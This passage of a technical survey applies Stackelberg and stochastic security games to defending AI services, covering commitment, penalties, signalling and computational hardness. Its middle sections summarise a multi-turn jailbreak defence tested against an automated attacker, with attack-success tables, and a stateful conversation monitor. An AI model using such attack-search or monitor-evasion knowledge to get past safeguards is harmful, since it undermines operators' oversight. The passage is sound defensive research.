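The reason is that the attacker expects to do better in the second period if asset 1 survives. With all three assets intact, it expects 0.62 in that period. If asset 1 is gone, the defender can cover each of the other two half the time, and the attacker, who still has to strike, expects −1.5. Destroying asset 1 therefore gains the attacker 1 now but lowers what it expects in the second period by 2.12. Over both periods, a strike on asset 1 is worth −0.5 to the attacker if the asset is uncovered and 0.62 if it is covered. Covering asset 1 makes the attacker more willing to strike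 it, because the asset would survive to be a target again.

The defender does best when the attacker strikes asset 3, but it can raise coverage there only until the attacker prefers another target. It therefore leaves asset 1 uncovered to make that asset as unattractive to the attacker as possible. The defender's expected payoff over both periods is then 3.41, compared with 2.43 if it uses the short-sighted coverage in the first period. If it put the unused capacity on asset 1, the attacker would switch to that asset and the defender's payoff would fall to −2.55.

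The plan again relies on the attacker breaking a tie in the defender's favour, here by striking asset 3. If the attacker gives the second period 95% of the weight of the first instead of 100%, it strictly prefers asset 1, and the defender gets −3.5. The defender can prevent this by lowering the coverage of asset 3 from 0.451 to 0.44. The attacker then strictly prefers asset 3 at either weight, and the defender still gets 3.33.

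Iqbal and colleagues also solve the example for every discount factor from 0 to 1. The best plan changes abruptly at 26/55, or about 0.47. Just below that point, the defender uses all its capacity, with coverage of about 0.29 on asset 1 and 0.36 on each of assets 2 and 3. Just above it, coverage of asset 1 drops to zero and the other two stay at about 0.36, so 29% of the capacity is idle. At 26/55, the attacker's gain from destroying asset 1 equals what it loses later, so covering that asset doesn't affect the attacker's choice.

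Both players' expected payoffs change smoothly through this point, where the defender's is about 2.09. A manager who watched only the expected payoff would not notice that a small revision to the discount factor had removed all protection from an asset. The discount factor is also one of the hardest numbers to estimate, because it describes how patient the attackers are.

### Whether attackers can walk away

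The whole effect depends on the attacker having to strike. Iqbal and colleagues point this out themselves and solve the example again with an attacker who may decline and receive zero. Losing asset 1 is then much less serious for the attacker, because in the second period it can sit out instead of striking at a loss. The best first-period coverage becomes 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32, with all capacity in use. Covering asset 1 deters the attacker again: it lowers the attacker's two-period payoff from that asset by 5/13. (The paper prints 395/2912 for this figure, which is 5/13 multiplied by the coverage of asset 1.)

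They also ran a random search over several thousand games with three assets and two periods, concentrating on those where the effect seemed most likely, and found no case of it when the attacker could decline. They leave open whether the effect can survive in other games.

Iqbal and colleagues think forced strikes suit combat, where the attacking force is already committed, better than poaching or illegal fishing, where staying at home is easy. Attacks on AI services look much more like poaching, because a hostile user can close the browser, wait for a new model or try a competitor. The operator should therefore assume that attackers can choose not to attack, and shouldn't use this example as a reason to leave a task unprotected or capacity idle.

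The other assumption, that a successful attack removes the target, also rarely holds for an AI service. After someone extracts bad medical advice, the service still answers medical questions. A successful attack more often gives the attacker something to use later, as with the compromised coding tool, and in that case the adjustment makes coverage more valuable.

An operator should still check for the reversal in one case, when an attack on a covered asset can succeed unnoticed. Such an attack earns nothing in the three-asset example, but protection in an AI service is often imperfect. Suppose an attack on an uncovered tool earns the attacker 1.2, but the operator notices and withdraws the tool. An attack on a covered tool earns only 1 but goes unnoticed, so the attacker can repeat it. Over two periods, the attacker gets 1.2 from the uncovered tool and 2 from the covered one, so it prefers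 the covered tool even when it is free not to attack. The sensible response is to improve detection or withdraw the covered tool, since leaving it uncovered on purpose would still let one attack through.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

The stages of a game can also be the turns of a single conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreak attempts this way. The state is the whole conversation so far. In each round the defender accepts the request, rejects it, or redirects the user to something safer. The attacker sees the response and writes the next message. If the attacker succeeds, it gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

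Han and Zhu work backwards from the end of the conversation, as in the attrition game. This shows why a response that does no harm now can still be a mistake. If redirecting a hostile user leads to a later jailbreak in 30% of cases, redirecting has a value of −0.3, while rejecting the request has a value of 0.

But with these payoffs the defender can always get 0, the best possible result, by rejecting every message, and nothing in the game rewards it for being useful. An operator that wanted to use the model would have to add a loss for turning away honest users. If refusing an honest user did 1% as much harm as a jailbreak, redirecting would be better than rejecting as long as fewer than about 3% of the users who reached that point were hostile. The operator would then have to estimate how likely a user is to be hostile, whereas Han and Zhu's game assumes that both sides know everything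 relevant.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) models a defender with incomplete information and compares three kinds of memory. One defender sees only the current message, another remembers the whole conversation, and a third, the "watchman", keeps a compressed record that it updates at every turn. A harmful conversation can consist of individually harmless messages, so the first defender can miss the attack. The watchman may catch it, but it can't recover anything it didn't record, so its designer has to decide in advance which facts will matter later. This is the same problem as choosing what to include in the game's state.

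There are too many possible conversations to list, so Han and Zhu explore a sample. Their defence, the "Purple Agent", simulates how an attacker might continue from the current point. It stores prompts that succeed in simulated or real attacks and refuses new ones that closely resemble them. Han and Zhu tested it against an automated attacker that concentrates on the most promising lines of attack. The table gives the average number of successful attacks over five runs of 100 rounds.

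| Model | Without the Purple Agent | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 | 20% |

With 200 rounds on DeepSeek-V3, the defence halved the number of successful attacks, from 79.0 to 39.4. Against a simpler attacker that didn't concentrate its search, it cut them by three-quarters, from 54.4 to 13.3. The defence helped on all four models, but it helped less against the better attacker. Dozens of attacks still succeeded in a typical long run, which is far too many for a task where a single success could be disastrous.

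Results in practice could be worse. The attacks came from the same kind of search that the Purple Agent uses to predict them, so the defence was well prepared for them. The numbers also vary a lot between runs, and all four models are now old. Han and Zhu describe the defence as highly targeted because it blocked few prompts, but they didn't measure how often it would refuse honest users.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from planning ahead. In the 200-round test against the stronger attacker, half the blocks came from simulated attacks and half from attacks that had already succeeded. A filter with no model of the future could have made the blocks based on past attacks. An operator could measure what the simulations add by running the same test without them and comparing how many honest requests each version refuses.

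## Choosing what the defender commits to

Working backwards from the last period, as in the coding-tool example, gives the best plan for an operator that announces its coverage one period at a time. An operator that can commit further ahead may do better, because attackers' choices in each period depend partly on what they expect in later ones.

The most demanding option is to commit to one plan for the whole game. The plan may depend on history, so it can specify how to treat a user who abused the service last month. The operator has to keep records and follow the plan even when it would rather not. Attackers have to know the plan and believe the operator will stick to it.

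A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the operator can write it down as one set of probabilities per state, while a plan that depends on history may be too long to write down. Attackers can learn a stationary policy by watching, but they still have to believe that it will stay in place.

With recommitment, the operator announces a new plan at each stage and commits to it only for that stage. Attackers need to believe only the current announcement, and they work out the rest from the operator's interests. In general, only this option leaves the operator with no reason to change its plan later, as Zhang and Zhou (2025) explain in *Stackelberg stopping games*. They also describe a naive planner, who plans the whole game, then solves the problem again at the next stage and switches to the new answer. Many organisations probably work this way. They think they have committed,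 but attackers who have seen them switch will expect them to do it again.

### A theorem that turned out to be false

An operator can lose by committing to a stationary policy, which ignores history. In 2012, Vorobeychik and Singh, whose harbour patrol appeared earlier, published a theorem that every discounted stochastic game with a leader has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which the leader's policy is stationary. Vincent Conitzer then gave them a counterexample with three states. They printed it in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, which labels the theorem "FALSE".

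With numbers filled in, the counterexample has three states. In the first, the attacker decides whether to abuse the service. If it does, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 100. In the second, the defender decides whether to impose a penalty. If it does, the attacker loses 100 and the defender loses nothing. In the third, nothing more happens. The game moves from each state to the next whatever the players do, and the discount factor is close enough to 1 to ignore.

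A stationary policy has to use the same penalty probability, *p*, in the second state whether or not the attacker abused the service. The attacker therefore expects 1 − 100*p* from abuse and −100*p* from good behaviour. Abuse is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so the attacker abuses the service and the defender loses 100.

A plan that depends on history can withhold the penalty until abuse occurs. The attacker then gets −99 from abuse and 0 from good behaviour, so it behaves, and the defender never has to impose the penalty and loses nothing. If the defender lost a million from abuse instead of 100, it would lose a million under the best stationary policy, but the threat would still reduce the loss to 0. This is why Vorobeychik and Singh now say that the best stationary policy can be "arbitrarily suboptimal".

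Their original proof went wrong in two places. It began with a stationary policy that was best for the defender in every state at once, but such a policy may not exist. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states, which can be thought of as a trial period and a permanent arrangement. The leader wants the follower to leave the trial and, with a discount factor of 1/8, does best by promising generous terms in the permanent arrangement. At the start of the trial, this policy is worth 5/7 to the leader, compared with 2/7 for the best policy without the promise. Once the permanent arrangement begins, however, the generous terms are worth −16/7 to the leader, while the terms it would prefer are worth 16/7.

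The other mistake was to work backwards. The proof started with an arbitrary plan and replaced its stages with the stationary policy one at a time, from last to first, on the grounds that each replacement could only help the defender. This treats the attacker's earlier choices as fixed. In Conitzer's game, removing the threat from the second state doesn't change the defender's payoff there, which is 0 with or without a penalty. But the defender loses 100 in the first state, because the attacker no longer has a reason to behave there.

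Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* that this can happen even if the planner changes a single stage and uses the correct long-run values for both players. So although adding continuation values to the payoffs solves the recommitment problem, it doesn't generally find the best plan for a defender who can commit to the whole game. The abstract for Vorobeychik and Singh on the original publisher's website still includes the claim that stationary policies suffice, so an engineer who reads only that could easily build on the false theorem.

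Stationary policies are enough if the players' payoffs are directly opposed and both discount the future equally, or if both players want exactly the same thing. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal discounting matters. In one of its examples, the leader can start collecting 1 per period from the follower once play reaches a certain state. A coin toss decides whether play goes there directly or the follower must first agree, in return for an immediate payment of 1. The follower's discount factor is 2/3, and it agrees only if the leader will start collecting with a probability of at most 75%.

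With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader does best by always collecting after the direct route and collecting 75% of the time after the other, which is worth 6.33. The best stationary policy, which has to treat both routes alike, is worth 5.32. An operator that is more patient than its attackers may therefore gain from using history even in a zero-sum game.

### Recording past abuse in the state

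In Conitzer's example, adding an "abused before" flag splits the second state in two, one for an attacker who abused the service and one for an attacker who didn't. A stationary policy can then impose the penalty only on the attacker who abused it, and the defender's loss falls from 100 to 0.

The example now has four states instead of three. In a larger game, each yes-or-no flag can double the number of states, so separate flags for ten accounts can multiply it by 1,024. The operator may also want to record how often and how recently each account abused the service.

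Maskin and Tirole's rule for choosing states would leave the flag out, because past abuse doesn't change anyone's later payoffs or options. Their rule suits players who can't commit to future actions, but an operator that can make binding threats should also include in the state any facts it wants to base those threats on.

Zhang and Zhou study games where each player decides when to stop, and they keep a more compact record by adding the follower's continuation value, the payoff it should expect from the rest of the game, to the state. In the abuse example, the defender would record −100 for the attacker after abuse and 0 after good behaviour, and could then take any later action that gives the attacker the recorded amount. This single number can replace a long history, but the operator has to know the attacker's payoffs to calculate it. Dibangoye and colleagues instead track every way the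 follower might have responded to the plan so far, which preserves the best result, but the record can become very large.

All these methods require the operator to notice abuse. Suppose its monitoring flags 80% of abusers and 10% of honest users, and it penalises a flagged user with probability *p*. Abuse raises the chance of a penalty by 0.7*p*, so the operator can deter it only if 70*p* is at least 1, which requires *p* to be at least about 1.4%. If monitoring flagged abusers and honest users at the same rate, the threat would not deter abuse, just like the threat in the original stationary policy.

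### Threats the defender would rather not carry out

So far the penalty has not reduced the defender's payoff. Suppose it now reduces it by 5, because the operator loses a customer's fees and has to handle an appeal. A defender who can commit still loses nothing, since the threat deters abuse and the defender never has to impose the penalty.

A recommitting defender, by contrast, lets the attacker go. By the second state, the abuse has already happened, and the penalty would reduce the defender's payoff by another 5 without recovering any of the 100 already lost. The attacker expects to go unpunished and so abuses the service. Adding a flag doesn't help, because the defender already knows what happened and has no reason to act on it.

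| What the defender commits to | Loss if the penalty is free | Loss if the penalty costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A whole-game plan that uses history | 0 | 0 |
| A stationary policy, no flag | 100 | 100 |
| A stationary policy, with flag | 0 | 0 |
| A new plan at each stage, with flag | 0 or 100 | 100 |

If imposing the penalty doesn't affect a recommitting defender's payoff, the defender is indifferent between imposing it and not, so the result depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do. The defender won't impose a penalty that lowers its own payoff even slightly, which favours the attacker.

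Promises have the same problem. Zhang and Zhou describe a sponsor who funds a project and a developer who works on it. Either can end the project at any of three dates, and both get 4 if it reaches the last one. If the sponsor says it will pull out at the second date, the developer leaves at once and the sponsor gets 2. (This is the figure in the paper's list of payoffs, but its commentary gives 1.) A sponsor who can commit promises to stay until the end and gets 4. But at the second date, it would get 5 by pulling out. A sponsor who can't commit would pull out then, and both sides know this. The sponsor's best option is therefore to end the project immediately and get 3.

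Bucarey and colleagues identify two kinds of game in which recommitment does as well as the best stationary policy: those where the follower cares only about the current stage, and those where the follower's actions don't affect which state comes next. In other games, the values of recommitment and the best stationary policy can differ. In their two-state example, where the leader's discount factor is 1/4, a leader starting in the trial gets 2/3 from the best stationary policy and 0 from recommitment.

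In Conitzer's original game, the attacker can't affect the next state, and a stationary policy and recommitment do equally well because both lose 100. Recommitment also gives up little against attackers who strike once and discard the account. Before choosing recommitment against attackers who want to keep their access, an operator should compare it with a plan that uses history.

Commitment has a downside when monitoring makes mistakes, because the operator then has to penalise some honest users. Suppose one user in 1,000 would abuse the service if undeterred, and monitoring has the error rates given above. If the operator penalises 2% of flagged users, it imposes about two penalties per 1,000 users and loses 10, well below the 100 it would lose from abuse. If it penalised every flagged user, it would impose 100 penalties and lose 500, five times the damage it was trying to prevent. The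 operator therefore does best to make the threatened penalty just likely enough to deter abuse, with a small margin for error.

### Warning attackers partway through

A defender can also commit to sending the attacker signals during play. This doesn't help in a one-shot game, because each signal would give the attacker particular odds for what the defender will do, and the defender could commit to the most favourable of those odds without signalling. Letchford and colleagues show that signals can be valuable in a stochastic game, where the attacker chooses more than once.

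In their example, the attacker can quit at the start and get 2. If it continues, it reaches a second choice, where it can stop and get 1 or go on to the end. At the end it gets 3 or 0, depending on a coin toss whose odds the defender has committed to. The defender gets 2 if the attacker stops at the second choice and 0 otherwise.

| When the attacker learns the toss | What the attacker does | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
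|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first choice | Quits after a bad toss, goes to the end after a good one | 2.5 | 0 |
| Between its two choices | Continues, then stops after a bad toss and goes on after a good one | 2 | 1 |
| After its second choice, or never | Quits at the start | 2 | 0 |

The signal helps the defender only if it comes between the attacker's two choices. An attacker that learned of a bad toss before the first choice would quit then, and one that still hadn't learned of it by the second would continue to the end. With a fair coin, the attacker is indifferent between quitting and continuing at the start, and weighting the coin slightly towards the good result makes it strictly prefer to continue.

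The hospital warnings discussed earlier fit this pattern. A person who had asked for a patient's record could still withdraw after seeing a warning, so the warning came between two decisions. An AI service could similarly tell a user partway through a suspicious session that further requests will go to a reviewer. The same message on the sign-up page might have no effect or send the attacker to a part of the service with weaker monitoring.

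The defender also has to commit to a rule for when it sends warnings. At the attacker's second choice, the defender always wants the attacker to stop, so it is tempted to report a bad toss every time. Attackers who notice this will ignore the signal. If an operator shows "this session is under review" to everyone, the message will soon deter nobody. To keep the warning effective, the operator has to let some suspicious sessions continue without one.

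### Whether an AI operator can commit

AI companies replace models often and change their rules even more often. A promise to keep a named model on medicines questions can last only as long as the model. Commitments to a level of protection or to a consequence are more durable, because the operator can keep them when it changes models. For example, it could commit to a second check on at least 60% of medicines questions, or to blocking any account caught misusing a tool from using that tool for a year.

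The operator then has to make the promise hard to break. It can write the rule into its contracts, or let software impose penalties automatically so that nobody weighs up the 5 after the abuse has happened. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) notes that a rational leader will depart from its announced plan if the followers can't tell, and adds an outside party that fines the leader for doing so. A regulator or an auditor could play this role for an AI service if it had enough access to see whether the operator was keeping its promise.

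Reputation can also help make the threat of a penalty credible. Suppose other attackers see whether the operator imposes the penalty, and one of them will abuse the service next period if it doesn't. The operator loses 5 now if it imposes the penalty and 100 next period if it doesn't, so it imposes the penalty if its discount factor is above 0.05. It no longer has this incentive if other attackers can't see penalties or if the service is about to close.

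*Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, summarises experiments on random games that support the idea that a long future can partly replace binding commitment. The leader can gain by choosing its favourite among the arrangements that both players would keep to anyway, and can gain more by binding itself to an arrangement it would otherwise abandon. Most of the gain came from the choice of arrangement, especially when the players put a high weight on the future, because each could then punish the other later. This is encouraging for an operator with long-standing business customers. It is much less relevant to anonymous users, who can open a new account and leave their history behind.

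For those users, the size of the penalty may matter more than the operator's credibility. An attacker who gains 1 from abuse and would lose 100 from a penalty is deterred if they think the chance of receiving it is more than 1%. If the penalty is the loss of an account worth 2, they have to think the chance is more than 50%. If they can replace the account for less than 1, threatening to close it won't deter them, however firmly the operator has committed. Before designing elaborate threats, an operator should find out how much its penalties would hurt the people it wants to deter.

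The defender could instead offer a reward. In another example from Bahmani and colleagues, the leader can persuade the follower to cooperate by making occasional concessions, which gives the leader a payoff of 6.6. If the leader can pay the follower directly, it offers 1/9 and ends up with 8.9. A bounty for reporting a weakness works in a similar way, although whoever reports it must trust the operator to pay.

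### What attackers need to know

Commitment changes attackers' behaviour only if they know about it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that "a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader". In the two-by-two game that introduced commitment, a leader who commits to playing Up half the time gets 2.5 if the follower knows. If the follower doesn't know, expects Up and plays Left, the leader gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would have got without committing.

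Secrecy can therefore undermine deterrence. The best plan in the three-task example deters attackers who attack only if they expect to gain more than 4. But if the operator keeps its coverage secret and attackers guess that only half of medicines questions are protected, they expect to gain 5 and attack. The operator then loses 3.75 on average instead of nothing. Secrecy helps when attackers overestimate the protection, but attackers who can easily probe the service will soon stop overestimating it.

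Kim and colleagues regard planning for an informed attacker as the conservative choice because operators rarely control exactly what attackers learn. Their argument works well for zero-sum payoffs. Under the original plan in the three-task example, a misinformed attacker can't do more damage than an informed one.

The argument can fail when payoffs aren't opposed. In the earlier variant, attackers value code at 8 and medicines at 4, and the operator steers them to code by covering two-thirds of code requests and one-third of medicines questions. A fully informed attacker expects 2.67 from either task and breaks the tie in favour of code, so the operator loses 2. An attacker who knows nothing about the coverage and picks the more valuable task also chooses code.

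Now suppose attackers have discovered the heavy protection on code but think medicines have none. They expect 2.67 from code and 4 from medicines, so they attack medicines, and the operator loses 6.67. This operator loses more when attackers know about part of the protection than when they know about all or none of it. The plan relied on attackers knowing about the protection on both code and medicines, so assuming an informed attacker was not the conservative choice.

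The operator could respond by announcing that it also protects a third of medicines questions. In practice, the share would be slightly more than a third so that attackers strictly prefer code. If the operator can't count on attackers hearing or believing the announcement, it should use the zero-sum plan and accept an expected loss of up to 3.75.

An operator that publishes its levels of protection should still keep each random draw secret. It should also keep secret how its classifiers recognise abuse, because that knowledge would help attackers disguise their requests. But it should announce its penalties, since a penalty can't deter attackers who don't know about it. In the abuse example, an operator that kept its threat secret would lose 100 to the abuse and then another 5 by carrying the threat out.

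## What can be computed, and at what cost

A plan that uses history can deter attacks that a simpler plan can't, but the operator first has to find it. Standard software solves the one-stage version of the three-task example almost instantly. With several stages, finding the best plan can be impractical even for a small service, and some methods return an inferior plan without any sign that something went wrong.

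### Why extra stages make a game hard to solve

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. If each of 20 tasks can be intact, under attack or compromised, there are 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. Storing a continuation value for each player in every state takes about 56 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. Computing the values is harder. If the one-stage game in each state takes a millisecond to solve, one pass through all the states takes 40 days on a single processor, and some methods need dozens of passes.

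Many of these states may be equivalent. If all 20 tasks have the same payoffs and change in the same way, only the number of tasks in each condition matters, which leaves 231 states. If the tasks instead fall into four groups of five similar tasks, there are 194,481 states, and a pass takes about three minutes. An operator should look for such groups before buying more computers.

It should also check which states the game can reach. In the attrition game of Iqbal and colleagues, each of *N* assets is either intact or destroyed, so each period has up to 2^*N* − 1 states with at least one asset intact, or 1,048,575 for 20 assets. But the attacker destroys at most one asset per period, so a five-period game that starts with all 20 assets can reach only 7,780 combinations of period and state.

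The number of possible histories grows faster than the number of states. Suppose the attacker in the three-task example can strike one task or wait in each period, and learns after each strike whether the task was covered. A full plan for the attacker specifies what to do after every outcome. There are 4 such plans for one period, 52 for two, 8,164 for three and about 200 million for four. The method used for the one-stage game solves one linear programme for each choice the attacker might make, so here it would have to solve one for each plan.

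When the operator can't see the current state, it has to plan using probabilities instead. If it rounds the probability that each of 20 accounts is compromised to the nearest percentage point, there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations. Rounding each probability to low, medium or high brings the number back to 3.5 billion. Nearly all the methods below assume that both sides see the current state, so an operator that can't tell which accounts are compromised has to make an approximation like this before using them.

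The attacker's response makes the defender's problem hard to solve even in tiny games. A small change in coverage can make the attacker switch targets, which makes the defender's payoff jump. With four possible actions in each of 20 states, the attacker has about a trillion stationary responses. Even with one response fixed, the defender's problem is nonlinear, because the coverage in one state multiplies continuation values that depend on the coverage in other states.

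### Which problems are easy and which are hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Letchford and colleagues note that linear programming finds the best mixed commitment in a one-stage game in polynomial time. This method assumes a full list of the defender's options. According to Dibangoye and colleagues, even the one-stage problem becomes NP-hard when a condensed description replaces the list, as it might if each patrol can cover many different sets of targets.

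A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Letchford and colleagues proved that computing most forms of commitment in stochastic games is NP-hard whenever future payoffs have any weight. The signals in the table are messages to the attacker during play, like the warnings discussed earlier.

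| What the defender's plan can depend on | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| The current state only | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of past stages | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The whole history | NP-hard | Exact solution left open, approximation in polynomial time |

The proof for stationary policies starts from 3SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Letchford and colleagues turn any such list into a game in which chance picks a clause and the defender picks one of its three alternatives. The defender then earns 1 if the attacker cooperates and nothing if the attacker refuses.

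If the alternative is "*x* is true", the attacker gets 1 immediately for refusing. If it cooperates, play moves to a state where the defender sets *x* to true or false, and the attacker gets 1 only if the defender chooses true. The attacker therefore cooperates only if the defender has committed to always choosing true. If the alternative is "*y* is false", refusing leads to the state for *y*, where the attacker gets 1 if the defender chooses true, while cooperating ends the game and gives the attacker 0. The attacker therefore cooperates only if the defender has committed to always choosing false.

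A stationary policy has to give *x* the same value whichever clause came up. The defender can expect the full payoff of 1 only if one assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast algorithm for finding the best stationary policy would also solve 3SAT quickly.

A defender who remembered the clause could set *x* to true after one clause and false after another. To prevent this, Letchford and colleagues insert enough empty stages for a defender with limited memory to forget the clause. For unlimited memory, they use the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. Each item becomes a benefit that the defender can take at the attacker's expense. If the items taken exceed the weight limit, the attacker stays out of the game and the defender gets nothing.

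These theorems mean that no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. The theorems don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long 3SAT takes to solve.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Software may still solve the game for a dozen-state service in seconds, and the theorems don't rule out a good approximation.

### Games with a fixed end

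Many deployment plans cover a fixed number of stages. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) classifies games with a fixed number of stages by whether the players take turns, whether chance is involved, and whether the defender can send signals. The table gives the paper's results, and earlier ones it cites, for games written as trees, in which every history has its own branch.

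| Type of game | Random plan without signals | Plan with signals |
|---|---|---|
| Players take turns, no chance events | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Players take turns, with chance events | NP-hard, but polynomial for any chosen accuracy | Polynomial |
| Players move at the same time | NP-hard, even without chance events | Polynomial |

Security games belong in the last row, because the attacker picks a target without seeing the defender's random draw. So unless the defender can send signals, adding stages makes the problem NP-hard, even if the only randomness comes from the players' own choices.

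Signals help because they let the defender reach any average of two achievable outcomes, so a single linear programme can search them all. In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, the attacker can leave at the start and get 2, or stay and later choose between two branches. The defender would like to mix an outcome worth 2 to itself and 1 to the attacker with one worth 1 to itself and 3 to the attacker. Without signals, the attacker picks the branch it prefers and the defender can get only 1. With signals, the defender tosses a coin, tells the attacker which branch to take, and threatens to minimise the attacker's payoff if it disobeys. The attacker then expects 2, which is just enough to make it stay, and the defender expects 1.5.

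The programme is polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of stages. If the defender covers one of three tasks and the attacker attacks one of them or waits, each stage multiplies the branches by 12. Five stages give about 250,000 final outcomes and ten give 62 billion. Merging branches that lead to the same state would shrink the game, but Bošanský and colleagues list the hardness of merged games with signals as an open question. They withdrew an earlier hardness result for these games after finding an error.

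### When no stationary policy is best from every state

The usual definition of a stationary equilibrium requires one policy that is best for the defender from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist, as the earlier example of a trial period and a permanent arrangement showed.

Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, describe another case with two states. The defender earns 1 in every period the attacker chooses to stay where it is. The defender can make the attacker stay in either state by penalizing departure from the other, but it can't hold the attacker in both. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that makes the attacker stay in one state is worth 10 to the defender if the game starts in that state and 9 if it starts in the other.

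This limitation matters less when the operator knows where its game starts, as it usually does. Bucarey and colleagues prove that a best stationary policy exists for any single starting state. If the start is uncertain, the operator can give each state a weight and maximise the weighted average. It should then solve the game again with different weights to see whether the policy changes. If it does, the operator is trading performance from one starting state against performance from another, and someone has to decide which matters more.

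### Methods that solve one period at a time

Working backwards, as in the coding-tool example, splits a long game into one-stage games, an approach sometimes called sequential decomposition. For a game with no fixed end, value iteration starts with continuation values of zero, solves the one-stage game in every state, uses the results as the new continuation values, and repeats until the values barely change.

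This works well when the players' payoffs are directly opposed and they discount the future equally. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) proves that a stationary equilibrium exists in such games and that value iteration finds it in polynomial time, although the time also depends on how many digits the payoffs have. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 passes are enough to cut the error to a hundredth of its initial size. They take about two and a half hours for the service with four groups of five tasks, and nearly five years on one processor for the one with 3.5 billion states.

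When the players' payoffs aren't opposed, value iteration can fail in several ways. In a two-state example from Bucarey and colleagues, where the attacker cares about the future, the values cycle forever if the defender's discount factor is above 1/3. Between 1/5 and 1/3, the values settle, but the resulting plan differs from the best stationary policy. Below 1/5, they settle even though no stationary policy is best from both states. In another of their games, value iteration would stay at the equilibrium if it started there, but it doesn't reach the equilibrium when it starts from zero.

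Kudo and Akimoto explain that value iteration can go wrong because it finds the defender's best plan assuming that the attacker's continuation values stay fixed. If the defender changes its policy in later states, those values change, and the attacker may choose differently now. An operator that announces a new plan every period can accept this, because it can't bind its later choices anyway, but one that means to commit to a single stationary policy may get the wrong answer.

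Value iteration finds the best stationary policy if attackers care only about the current period or can't affect the next state. Attackers can't affect the next state if, for example, the state is a release phase that only the operator can change. Bucarey and colleagues prove an error bound for these cases. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping when no value changes by more than 0.0001 gives a policy whose value is within 0.0018 of the best.

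They tested value iteration on patrols of 5, 10 and 15 locations, with up to 452 states. For ten locations and an attacker who cared only about the current period, planning ahead raised the defender's average payoff from 8.4 to 10.0 when the locations formed a ring and from 6.7 to 9.1 when they formed a line. Planning ahead gained nothing when every location was directly linked to every other, presumably because the defender could quickly correct a bad position.

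With a patient attacker, value iteration still settled in every test. On the ring, its plan gave the defender an average of −17.7, compared with 6.8 for the plan that ignored the future. The comparison is unfair because Bucarey and colleagues evaluated the latter plan against the response of a short-sighted attacker. A patient attacker could have responded better and might have done much more damage. The two-state example is stronger evidence that value iteration can settle on a poor plan.

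Kudo and Akimoto offer a safer way to improve an existing policy. Their version of policy iteration works out how the attacker would respond to each proposed policy, and accepts the policy only if a one-period look-ahead shows the defender doing at least as well from every state. They prove that the defender's true payoff then never falls in any state, so the operator can stop at any time with a policy at least as good as the one it started with.

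The final policy may not be the best. If the defender's discount factor is 0.9, another policy could improve on it in every state, as long as the smallest improvement is at most 90% of the largest. The guarantee that no such policy exists holds only for a defender who ignores the future. The method also has to search the whole space of policies at each step, which Kudo and Akimoto acknowledge may be impractical, and it needs the transition probabilities and the attacker's best response.

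### Methods that search over whole plans

Vorobeychik and Singh write the search for a stationary policy as one large optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which action the attacker takes in each state, and the constraints require that action to be the attacker's best. The exact problem is non-linear and hard to solve, but restricting each probability to a few values gives an approximation that is linear apart from the yes-or-no variables.

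The approximation was much faster and found better policies in their tests. With six states, the defender's average payoff was 11.26 for the approximation with five allowed probabilities and 9.64 for the exact version. The solver for the exact version evidently stopped at policies that were not the best, so an exact formulation doesn't guarantee an exact answer. The solver that Bucarey and colleagues used for the exact version ran out of memory on their patrol games.

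Vorobeychik and Singh also give a limit on the error from restricting the probabilities, but the limit is wrong. Suppose an operator can cover one of two tasks, the operator loses 1 and the attacker gains 1 if an uncovered task is attacked, and staying away is worth 0.51 to the attacker. Covering each task half the time deters the attack, so the operator loses nothing. If the software can use only the probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the attacker strikes the less protected task and the operator loses 0.67, well above the published limit of 0.17. The proof fails because rounding the coverage can change the attacker's choice. An operator that uses this method should solve the game with several different sets of probabilities and look for jumps in the result.

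If the operator can send signals and use the whole history, the approximate method of Letchford and colleagues is an alternative. For each state, it keeps a polygon of payoff pairs the two players might achieve, and repeatedly removes pairs that would require the attacker to act against its own interests. In tests on random games, the running time grew in proportion to the number of states and the number of action pairs. The method keeps every exact solution, but it can also keep plans that the attacker could gain slightly by deviating from. A deviation that gains the attacker 0.01 could reduce the operator's payoff by far more, so the plan should make following it better for the attacker than deviating by some margin.

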